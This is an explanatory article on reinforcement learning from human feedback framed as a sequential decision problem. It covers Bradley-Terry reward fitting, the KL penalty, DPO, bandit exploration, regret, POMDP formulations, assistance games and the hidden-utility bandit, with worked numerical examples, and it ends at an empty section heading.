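# Alignment as a sequential decision problem under limited human feedback

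## Background: learning from human comparisons, and bandit problems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers of language models use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. It is one of the main techniques of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want. The judgements are expensive, and developers must repeatedly decide what to ask next and how far to act on the judgements they already have. Statisticians have studied repeated choices of this kind since at least 1933, often through the bandit problem, a simplified version in which a learner must find the best of several options by trying them.

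### The preference-training loop

The loop begins with a language model that already answers questions in a usable way. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a given prompt. The developer draws a prompt from a collection, samples two responses from the policy, and asks a *rater* which is better. The rater may be a paid worker, a user of the product, or another model standing in for a person. A prompt with its two responses is a *preference query*, and the *feedback budget* is the number of queries that training may use, or their total cost.

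The developer fits a *reward model* to the collected answers. This model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The developer can stop there, or send new responses from the adjusted policy to the raters and repeat the process.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats a 2017 experiment as the main reference for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that experiment, people compared clips of agents playing Atari video games. The recipe that became standard for language models came from OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which combined supervised training on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model fitted to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.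 Later projects used more data and more rounds of training. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million preference pairs, and Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program can replace the human rater. According to Lambert, human preferences are still used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

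### From choices to scores

A rater's answer is a single bit, and the reward model has to turn many such bits into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

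$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If $y$ has a reward of 2 and $y'$ a reward of 1, the difference is 1, so the rater prefers $y$ with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and picks the worse response the other 27 per cent of the time. Asking again reduces the developer's *epistemic uncertainty* about the size of the difference, which is the kind that more data removes, but it doesn't make the rater's answers less random.

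The developer fits the reward model by choosing scores that make the observed comparison results as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of $-\log \sigma(\text{winner's score} - \text{loser's score})$. With a score difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the response with the higher score won and 1.31 if it lost, so surprising results affect the fitted scores more. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change it. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot establish that a good response to one prompt has a higher reward than a good response to another.

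### The KL penalty and the policy that it favours

A policy that chases the reward model without restraint soon produces responses unlike any that the raters saw, and there the scores mean little. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

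where $r$ is the reward model's score. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the new policy generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving, and the whole second term is the *KL penalty*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

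This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. To prove that this policy is optimal, we solve its formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective leaves, for each prompt, $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

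A small example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2, and B's reward is one point higher. The best policy raises B's probability to 0.40 with $\beta = 1$, to 0.65 with $\beta = 0.5$, and to more than 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy still influences the result. A response that it makes a million times less likely than another needs a reward about $14\beta$ higher to become equally likely, and a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Raters also seldom see such responses, which is why some training methods add an exploration bonus.

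In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response, so developers approach the solution through many small adjustments of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same formula so that the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the raters' answers, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step.

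### Bandit problems

"One-armed bandit" is an old nickname for a slot machine. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own average. The gambler doesn't know these averages and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. *Exploitation* is pulling the arm that has paid best so far, and *exploration* is pulling another arm to learn about it. *Regret* is the total value lost by not always pulling the best arm, calculated as the difference between the best arm's average and the chosen arm's average, summed over all rounds.

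*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a two-arm example in which a greedy learner can settle on the worse arm. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The learner tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability one quarter, arm 2 gives 0 on its first trial. Its average then stays at 0, below arm 1's 0.5, and the learner never tries it again. This loses an average of 0.25 per round, or about 250 over a thousand rounds. The learner can also abandon arm 2 after a first success, if a few early failures bring its average below 0.5. Including those cases, the probability of ending on the wrong arm is one third, even if the learner settles ties in favour of arm 2.

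Greedy choice fails here because feedback is partial. If the learner saw the rewards of both arms in every round, it could be greedy without harm, because new data would correct its average for arm 2. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chooses, so a mistaken estimate can stop it from collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

One simple fix is to pull a random arm every so often, which works but wastes trials. Russo and colleagues consider a learner who has pulled two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might be better. Random exploration still tries the second and third arms equally often.

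*Thompson sampling* divides the trials more sensibly. The learner keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the unknown averages given the results so far. Each round it draws one hypothesis at random from the belief, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates the belief with the result. If each arm either succeeds or fails and the belief starts out uniform, the update adds one to that arm's count of successes or failures. In the three-arm case, the rule picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which match the belief's probabilities that each arm is the best. William Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for clinical trials, and researchers largely ignored it until this century.

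*Optimism* achieves a similar result without random draws. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the general principle that the learner should find the most favourable environment consistent with the data and act as though it were the true one. The best-known version is the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB). As *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) defines it, the learner scores each arm by its average so far plus a bonus of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it has pulled that arm and $C$ grows slowly with the length of the problem. In the unlucky start above, with $C$ fixed at 2 for simplicity, arm 1 scores $0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32$ after two more pulls, while arm 2 still scores $0 + 1.41 = 1.41$. The learner therefore returns to arm 2 in the fifth round and gets the chance to correct its first impression. A pull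 made only because of the bonus can turn out badly, but it also shrinks that arm's bonus, so such mistakes cannot go on for long.

These differences affect how fast regret grows over $T$ rounds with $A$ arms. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, greedy regret can grow in proportion to $T$, while well-tuned random exploration limits regret to order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and UCB limits it to order $\sqrt{AT}$. No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{AT}$ rate in the worst case. Later rules, such as information-directed sampling, weigh an action's regret against the information it yields.

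Greedy learning can work well when there are many arms, even though it does poorly in the two-arm case. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compared it with UCB across many numbers of arms and lengths of play, and found a range in which greedy did better. When many arms are nearly as good as the best, a greedy learner quickly settles on one of them while UCB is still trying each arm for the first time. UCB did better over long horizons. Greedy learning's advantage may matter for language models, since a prompt can have many acceptable responses but few labels.

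### The contextual dueling bandit

In preference training, unlike with the slot machine, every round brings a new prompt, and the learner sees only which of two responses the rater preferred, never a payout. Earlier work on "dueling bandits" had covered learning from comparisons. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added the changing context. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then matched each element of the problem to language-model training.

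A contextual dueling bandit consists of a set of contexts with a probability distribution over them, a set of actions, and an unknown function $P$ that gives the probability of one action beating another in a given context. In round $t$:

1. the environment draws a context $x_t$;
2. the learner picks two actions, $y_t$ and $y'_t$;
3. the environment returns one bit $z_t$, which equals 1 with probability $P(y_t \succ y'_t \mid x_t)$ and 0 otherwise.

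| In the bandit | In preference training |
|---|---|
| Context $x_t$ | The prompt |
| Actions $y_t$ and $y'_t$ | The two responses in a preference query |
| Outcome $z_t$ | The rater's choice |
| Unknown function $P$ | The rater's preferences, often in Bradley-Terry form |
| Learner | The policy together with any reward model and the rule that selects responses |
| Number of rounds $T$ | The feedback budget, counted in queries |

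An action here is a complete response of any length. The problem is a bandit because a choice changes what the learner knows but not the situation. Standard RLHF meets this condition by construction because, as Lambert explains, the prompts come from a dataset and the response to one prompt does not determine the next. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) draws the same line between bandits, which work from immediate feedback, and full Markov decision processes, in which an action also moves the world into a new state. A conversation of several turns does not fully meet the condition, because the model's first answer shapes the user's second question.

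The match is looser on timing. A bandit learner receives each answer before it chooses the next pair, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that preference training typically uses a fixed batch of comparisons. In practice, *offline* training collects all labels before training starts, *periodic* training collects them in a few large rounds, and *online* training collects small batches and updates after each. The bandit description fits online training best. Offline training runs the loop once, so no answer can influence a later question. The bandit definition also has no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues interpret the penalty as a form of pessimism that guards against errors in the reward model where data are scarce.

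Comparisons may not identify a best response, because raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dudík and colleagues define the best policy as the *von Neumann winner*, which may be randomised and wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. If each of the three responses beats the next with probability 0.7, choosing each with probability 1/3 is such a policy. The Bradley-Terry model excludes cycles because it places all responses to a prompt on a single scale. If raters' preferences fit this model, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest expected reward.

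### Regret and the final policy gap

With Bradley-Terry rewards, Liu and colleagues write the regret of one round as the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two on show:

$$R_t = r^*(x_t, y^*_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r^*(x_t,y_t) + r^*(x_t,y'_t)\big).$$

If the best response has a reward of 2 and the rater sees responses worth 1 and 0, the regret is 1.5. Regret is zero when the learner shows the best response twice. But the rater is equally likely to pick either of two identical responses, whatever the rewards are, so that query provides no information about the rewards.

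The *final policy gap* is the expected reward of the best policy minus the expected reward of the policy that the developer delivers at the end. It does not count anything that happened during learning. Bandit researchers call it simple regret, and Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two trials to show how it differs from regret. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the participants are patients and every wrong treatment harms someone, so regret is the right measure. When a cosmetics firm tests several formulas for a cream before selling one, what matters is the quality of the cream it sells, which simple regret measures.

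Labels for language models come from both kinds of setting. When a company gathers comparisons from live users, as ChatGPT does when it occasionally offers a user two answers, the users rely on the responses being compared, so regret matters. When paid raters compare responses before release, nobody relies on those responses, and a bad one costs no more to label than a good one. The developer then wants the smallest final policy gap for the budget. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) likewise notes that a learner can often use its samples better when learning and deployment are separate phases. A company that trains its next model on comparisons from live users cares about both regret and the final policy gap.

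Low regret gives some assurance about the final gap. If a learner makes its final choice at random, in proportion to how often it pulled each arm, its expected gap equals its expected regret divided by the number of rounds. But minimizing regret limits how small the gap can become. Bubeck and colleagues prove, for bandits with at least three arms that pay 0 or 1, that if an algorithm guarantees regret of order $\varepsilon(n)$ after $n$ rounds, then on some arrangement of the arms its expected final gap is at least of order $e^{-D\varepsilon(n)}$, where $D$ is a constant. The best algorithms for regret achieve $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n$, so their final gap shrinks no faster than a power of $n$, whereas pulling all arms equally often makes it shrink exponentially. An algorithm with low regret pulls the arms that look bad only a logarithmic number of times, so it has little protection against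 misjudging one of them.

That result concerns large $n$. For small and moderate numbers of rounds, the same authors found, in theory and in simulations, that strategies designed for low regret can leave a smaller final gap than equal sampling. Preference training has few labels relative to the number of possible responses, so using paid raters does not by itself justify spreading queries evenly.

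## The whole training process written as one decision problem

In the contextual dueling bandit, a learner repeatedly picks two responses and sees which one a rater prefers. A developer also has to decide when to refit the reward model, update the policy and release it. Refitting takes computing time, updating changes which responses the policy will produce from then on, and releasing puts the policy in front of users while the developer still has doubts about it. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) can cover all of these choices. It models repeated decisions in which an action can change the situation and the decision-maker sees only part of it. In preference training, the developer sees its own models, data and budget, but cannot directly see the raters' preferences.

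### States and actions

The hidden state $\theta$ is a full description of the raters' preferences. It determines the reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ of every response and, through the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of every answer to a comparison. The observed state $s$ consists of the current policy, the reward model, the policy in public use (if any), the comparisons collected so far and the remaining feedback budget. At each step the developer takes one of five kinds of action.

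| Action | Change in the observed state | New evidence about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a preference query | One more comparison, less budget | One answer |
| Refit the reward model | A new reward model | None |
| Adjust the policy | A new policy, which produces different responses | None |
| Release | The current policy goes into public use | None, unless users send feedback |
| Stop | Training ends and the released policy stays in use | None |

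Asking is a very large set of actions, one for each prompt and pair of responses. Adjusting is also a set of actions, since the developer can change the policy a little or a lot.

Refitting the reward model brings no new evidence because it only reprocesses answers the developer already has. A learner with unlimited computing power could reason from those answers directly, without a reward model. Real developers can act on the answers only through a fitted model, so the timing of refits matters for them.

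### Updating the belief

Since the developer cannot see $\theta$, it keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, the probability that it gives to each possible description of the preferences. Suppose it asks the query $q = (x, y, y')$ and receives the answer $z$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(z \mid q, \theta)\; b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(z \mid q, \theta')\; b(\theta')}.$$

The numerator multiplies the old probability of $\theta$ by the probability of this answer if $\theta$ were true. The denominator adds up the same product over all possible values of $\theta$, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

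Suppose a developer has only two hypotheses, equally likely at first. Under one, response A has a reward one point higher than response B, and under the other, B's reward is one point higher. If a rater prefers A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second answer in favour of A raises it to 0.88. If the gap were three points under each hypothesis, raters would answer more consistently, and a single answer in favour of A would raise the probability to 0.95.

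### The Bellman equation

The developer wants a rule that picks the best action for every combination of observed state and belief. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a}\Big[\,u(s,b,a) - c(s,a) + \sum_{s',\,z} P(s', z \mid s, b, a)\; V(s', b')\Big].$$

- $V(s,b)$ is the highest total value that the developer can expect from now on, given the observed state $s$ and the belief $b$.
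- The maximum runs over the actions available in $s$. Asking is available only while some budget remains.
- $u(s,b,a)$ is the expected value that users get from the released policy during this step. It averages over $b$, because the developer doesn't know how much users value the responses. If the action is to stop, $u$ covers all future uses and the final sum is zero.
- $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the action, such as a rater's fee or computing time, in the same units as $u$.
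- The sum averages the value of the next situation over everything that could happen. After a query, $z$ is the rater's answer and $b'$ is the updated belief. After a refit or a policy adjustment there is no answer, so $b' = b$, and $s'$ depends on how the training run turns out.

The equation contains no KL penalty, but a developer can subtract one from $u$ or limit the size of each adjustment.

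A query has a cost and no immediate benefit to users, so the only reason to make one is to increase the final sum. The *value of information* of an answer is how much it is expected to improve later decisions, before subtracting the query's cost. An answer that could not change any later decision has no value of information, however much it changes the belief.

### A worked example

A small example shows why the later steps matter. A developer has a known policy worth 0.70 per use and a new policy whose value per use equals its approval rate, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. At a cost of $c$, a rater will judge whether one response from the new policy is acceptable. A yes-or-no question keeps the arithmetic simpler than a comparison would. The developer expects $N$ future uses and will choose one policy for all of them.

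Without asking the rater, the developer expects the new policy to be worth 0.50, so it picks the known one, which is worth 0.70. A favourable answer raises the new policy's expected value to 2/3, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 1/3. Both are below 0.70, so the developer would pick the known policy either way. A single answer therefore has zero value of information, and a developer looking only one question ahead never asks.

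Two favourable answers change the decision, because they raise the expected value to 0.75. The first answer is favourable with probability 1/2, and the second is favourable after a favourable first with probability 2/3, so both are favourable with probability 1/3. The gain in that case is 0.05 per use, or 1/60 per use when averaged over all possible answers.

The Bellman equation finds the best plan by working backwards. After one favourable answer, the developer can stop and get $0.70N$, or ask again. Asking again leads to the new policy with probability 2/3 and the known one with probability 1/3, which gives

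$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.75N) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.70N) - c \approx 0.733N - c.$$

After an unfavourable first answer, one more question cannot help, so the developer stops with $0.70N$. At the start, asking is therefore worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.733N - c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70N) - c \approx 0.717N - 1.5c.$$

The expected cost is $1.5c$ because the developer pays for the second question only half the time. Asking is better than the certain $0.70N$ when $N/60$ exceeds $1.5c$, which requires more than $90c$ future uses. If one answer costs as much as ten units of user value, the threshold is 900 uses. A developer who had to buy both answers together would pay $2c$ and need more than $120c$ uses.

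After one favourable answer, a second question is worthwhile whenever $N$ is more than $30c$, which is a lower threshold than for the first question. A developer with $50c$ future uses should therefore not start asking, but should ask one more question if it happens to get a favourable answer without asking. Allowing a third question after two favourable answers lowers the threshold for starting to about $73c$, because the developer gains more from a policy that passes three times. Learning the exact approval rate would gain the developer 0.045 per use on average, which is the most that any number of questions can achieve. The two-question plan captures a little over a third of that gain.

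The same thing can happen when a language model starts to produce an unfamiliar style of answer. A few labels may not justify moving the policy towards that style, while a few dozen might. A rule that scores each query by its immediate effect on the policy would then collect none of those labels.

### Why exact solution is out of reach

The example is easy to solve because the whole belief can be described by two counts, the number of favourable answers and the number of unfavourable ones. With up to 100 questions, there are 5,151 possible pairs of counts, and a computer can work backwards through all of them almost instantly. With ten new policies whose approval rates are unrelated, and the same limit of 100 questions in total, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible beliefs.

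Language models pose a far larger problem. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) can produce about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. The hidden state $\theta$ assigns a reward to each of them for every prompt. Learning is possible only because similar responses have related rewards, but these relationships also mean that no short list of counts describes the belief exactly.

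The observed state is just as hard to work with because it includes the policy's billions of parameters, and the developer can't know exactly what an adjustment will produce without running it. Planning five adjustments ahead, with ten options for each, would involve 100,000 possible final models.

Theoretical results suggest that no shortcut works for every problem of this kind. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, cite complexity results from 1987 and 2003 as the basis for the common view that deciding under uncertainty about rewards is computationally intractable. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, note that even simple bandit problems can be written as POMDPs, but practitioners rarely use POMDP solvers on them. They instead use Thompson sampling or upper-confidence-bound rules, which explore well without computing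 the value of every future belief.

The simplest bandit problems have an exact and practical solution, the Gittins index of 1979. It gives each arm a score that depends only on that arm's history, and the learner pulls the arm with the highest score. Jeon and Van Roy note that the conditions that make the index easy to compute do not hold in their problem, where asking a person is a separate action with its own cost.

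### Three long-term effects

A choice made during training can have consequences long afterwards by changing what the developer knows, which responses and data appear later, or the people who give the feedback.

The first effect works through the belief. In the worked example, the first question is worth asking only because a favourable answer makes a second question worthwhile. A standard bandit fully represents this effect because its learner explores for the same reason.

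The second effect works through the observed state. In the earlier case, the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2. If the reward model wrongly scores A one point higher than B and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for that reward model produces B about once in 88,000 responses. If the developer draws its next queries from this policy, raters will hardly ever see B, and the mistake will persist through many rounds of labelling.

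The data can also change what the reward model learns about responses that still appear. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out that a fitted reward model depends on the policy that generated the comparisons, even with unlimited data. This can happen whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as in the earlier cycle where raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. If the comparisons cover all three pairs equally, the fitted scores are equal. If the policy stops producing C, only comparisons of A with B remain, and A's fitted score is 0.85 points higher than B's, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Munos and colleagues argue that developers therefore have to retrain the reward model from scratch in each round. They also expect, but haven't measured, that a model which compares two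 responses directly would carry over better between rounds.

A standard bandit represents only part of this second effect. Its feedback is partial, but every arm remains available in every round, whereas a policy can almost stop producing a response. Some extended bandits represent more of the effect. For example, Chen and colleagues describe one for choosing which of several language models to fine-tune, in which a model's reward rises with further training and then levels off.

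The third effect is on the people themselves. A rater who reads hundreds of confident answers may come to expect confidence, and users may change what they want after months with an assistant. The equations above leave this out because they hold $\theta$ fixed. To include it, the belief update needs an extra term for how preferences move:

$$b'(\theta') \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} P(\theta' \mid \theta, a)\; P(z \mid q, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

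The new term $P(\theta' \mid \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns preferences $\theta$ into $\theta'$. A standard bandit has no such term. Non-stationary bandits let rewards drift over time, but the drift usually doesn't depend on the learner's actions. Models of changing preferences explicitly include the effect of actions on preferences, and anyone using them must also decide whether the old or the new preferences should count.

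### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Treating human preferences as the hidden part of a decision problem predates RLHF for language models. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. At each step, both observe the state of the world and act, and each sees the other's action. Both do best when the robot works out what the person wants and the person helps it do so.

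Games in which several players each hold private information are extremely hard to solve, but here only the person has any, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a POMDP with one decision-maker. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible reward parameters, so 100 world states and 50 possible parameters give 5,000 hidden states. Some best pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, which are the two arguments of $V(s,b)$.

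They also give a small example in which a person has good reason to mislead a learner that takes every action at face value. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone thinking only of their own output would make two staples. The robot would infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

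In preference training, a rater who knows that their answers train a model may answer in order to steer it. The update in the previous formulas does not account for this, because it assumes that each answer is a noisy report of the rater's preference.

The same work shows that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should act on its average estimate of the reward. The developer in the worked example does the same when it compares 2/3 with 0.70. The developer's uncertainty about the new policy matters only while it can still ask.

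Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning differs from preference training in who makes the decisions. The robot acts alongside the person and has no reward model to refit or policy to release. The theory also assumes that $\theta$ never changes, so, like a standard bandit, it leaves out effects on people.

Researchers now usually call these problems *assistance games*, and for years they could solve only very small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the POMDP might still be very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave a modified Bellman update that uses the person's full knowledge and still finds the best solution. Even so, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies considered fewer than 20 possible goals.

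In their own game, an assistant helps a person build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft, without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses the person wants. They first fixed a model of how people build, which turns the assistant's side of the game into a POMDP. They then tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's moves were wrong and earned a penalty, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several PPO versions placed only about 7 per cent of the goal structure.

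AssistanceZero, their alternative, trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses those predictions to search ahead. Its assistant built 27 per cent of the house. Together, the assistant and the simulated person completed 80 per cent of the house, with the person taking 158 building actions. Alone, the simulated person completed 71 per cent and took 200 actions. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant.

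The result shows that approximate planning over an enormous set of possible goals can work. It does not solve the training problem, because the researchers had a collection of finished houses to use as goals and could practise with a simulated person for as long as they liked. A developer can simulate raters too, but the quality of the simulation depends on human labels, which are scarce.

Jeon and Van Roy doubt that planning is the right approach. They object that the 2016 game assumes both players already know how the world works, and that casting alignment as a POMDP leads researchers towards solvers that don't scale. They prefer bandit methods such as information-directed sampling, applied to a problem, related to the hidden-utility bandit, in which the agent must learn about the world and the person together.

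### From the agent's decisions to the trainer's

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) frames alignment as a sequential decision problem in which an agent acts in an environment step by step, and a solution is a policy whose behaviour fits the user's intentions. Formally, the environment is a POMDP without a reward function. A reward model trained on the user's feedback supplies the rewards instead, and the agent and the reward model learn at the same time.

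The decisions in this framework are the agent's actions, such as keystrokes or motor movements. Leike and colleagues deliberately leave open how the user and agent communicate, so the choice of query and the timing of a refit are not actions in their model. One reason they give for using a reward model is that reinforcement learning needs too many trials for a person to judge each one. The reward model can provide the reward for most of them, which reduces the amount of human feedback needed.

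In their January 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues write that alignment can be seen as "repeatedly choosing alignment actions" under uncertainty about their long-term effects. The actions they name are the trainer's three choices: preference queries, reward model updates and policy adjustments. They cite two papers for this view, one on direct preference optimisation (DPO) and one on Nash learning.

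Neither paper models that process. Rafailov and colleagues fit the policy to existing comparisons, so DPO has no rule for choosing queries, no feedback budget and no belief state. It also has no separate reward model to update.

Munos and colleagues do use the language of contextual bandits. They train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then compute a policy that no other policy beats under that model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes their analysis as assuming a known preference model, which leaves nothing to learn by asking people for more feedback. They mention repeated rounds of data collection only in their argument about reusing the preference model. The two papers therefore support one item on the survey's list, policy adjustment, and treat it as optimisation using feedback that has already been collected.

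Chen and colleagues propose a framing for the combined problem, but they define no state, transition rule or objective for it and prove no theorem about it. They then treat alignment as a bandit problem, although a standard bandit captures only some of the long-term effects they have just mentioned. The studies they review mostly apply bandit methods to one choice at a time, such as which comparison to label or which part of a long document to use when generating responses. Chen and colleagues also report that exploration and policy updates affect each other, and that poorly controlled exploration can destabilise training. They list coordinating several alignment decisions among the opportunities for future work.

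## Choosing between asking people and acting

Much of the full problem's size comes from the policy and the reward model, so some researchers leave both out and study only the choice between asking and acting. At each step, an agent either acts and earns a reward it never sees, or takes a penalty to ask a person a question whose answer helps it estimate those rewards.

### The hidden-utility bandit

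*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) defines a *hidden-utility bandit* with items, arms and raters (which the paper calls teachers). Each item has a utility that the raters know and the agent does not. Pulling an arm produces an item at random, with probabilities that the agent also has to learn. The agent sees the item and receives its utility, but never sees the amount. Instead of pulling an arm, the agent can ask a rater to compare two items, which means paying the rater's fee and giving up whatever utility it could have received in that step.

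The raters all have the same preferences but differ in cost and reliability. A rater with reliability $k$ picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $\sigma\big(k\,[U(i)-U(j)]\big)$, where $U$ is their shared utility function. This is the Bradley-Terry model when $k=1$. A rater with $k=0$ answers at random, and a rater with a very high $k$ almost always picks the better item. The model treats any disagreement between raters as noise. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time in well-known RLHF projects.

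The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. The items are application papers worth 8, benchmark papers worth 5 and theory papers worth 1. The arms are three conferences with different mixtures of these types. ICLR has 80 per cent application papers and 20 per cent theory, so its papers are worth 6.6 on average. ICML has 20 per cent application papers and 80 per cent benchmark, for an average of 5.6. The third conference, AAAI, averages 3.2. The raters are three professors with reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50.

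Knowing how the types rank is not enough to choose between ICLR and ICML. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the ranking would be the same, but ICLR would average 5.0 and ICML 5.2. The most reliable professor would give the same answers in both cases. Freedman and colleagues point out that a noisier rater can be more informative, because such a rater makes more mistakes when the values are closer together. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 would prefer application to benchmark papers 82 per cent of the time if application papers were worth 8, and 62 per cent if they were worth 6, so a few dozen answers would distinguish the two cases. With a reliability of 0.01, the figures would be 50.75 and 50.25 per cent, and distinguishing the cases would take more than ten thousand answers.

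### Planning ahead with a fixed hidden state

The hidden-utility bandit is a small POMDP. Its hidden state never changes and consists of the item utilities and the arms' probabilities. At each step, the agent either pulls an arm or queries a rater. Pulling an arm returns an item, and the reward is the arm's expected utility. Querying a rater returns a comparison, and the reward is minus that rater's query penalty. The agent applies Bayes' rule directly to a grid of possible utilities, so it has no reward model to refit.

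Freedman and colleagues solve it with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Before each real step, the agent draws a possible hidden state from its belief and simulates a series of actions and answers as if that state were true. After many simulations, it takes the action with the best average result. Each simulation follows the search tree to a limited depth and then estimates the remaining reward with a simple rule. The best of the three rules they compared was to keep pulling the arm that the simulated belief favours.

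Freedman and colleagues call their method *active teacher selection*. It looks several steps ahead, whereas an earlier method scored each rater by the effect of a single answer. With enough simulations per step, the chosen action converges to the best one, but they prove no guarantee for a realistic number of simulations.

### Recommending papers and testing vaccines

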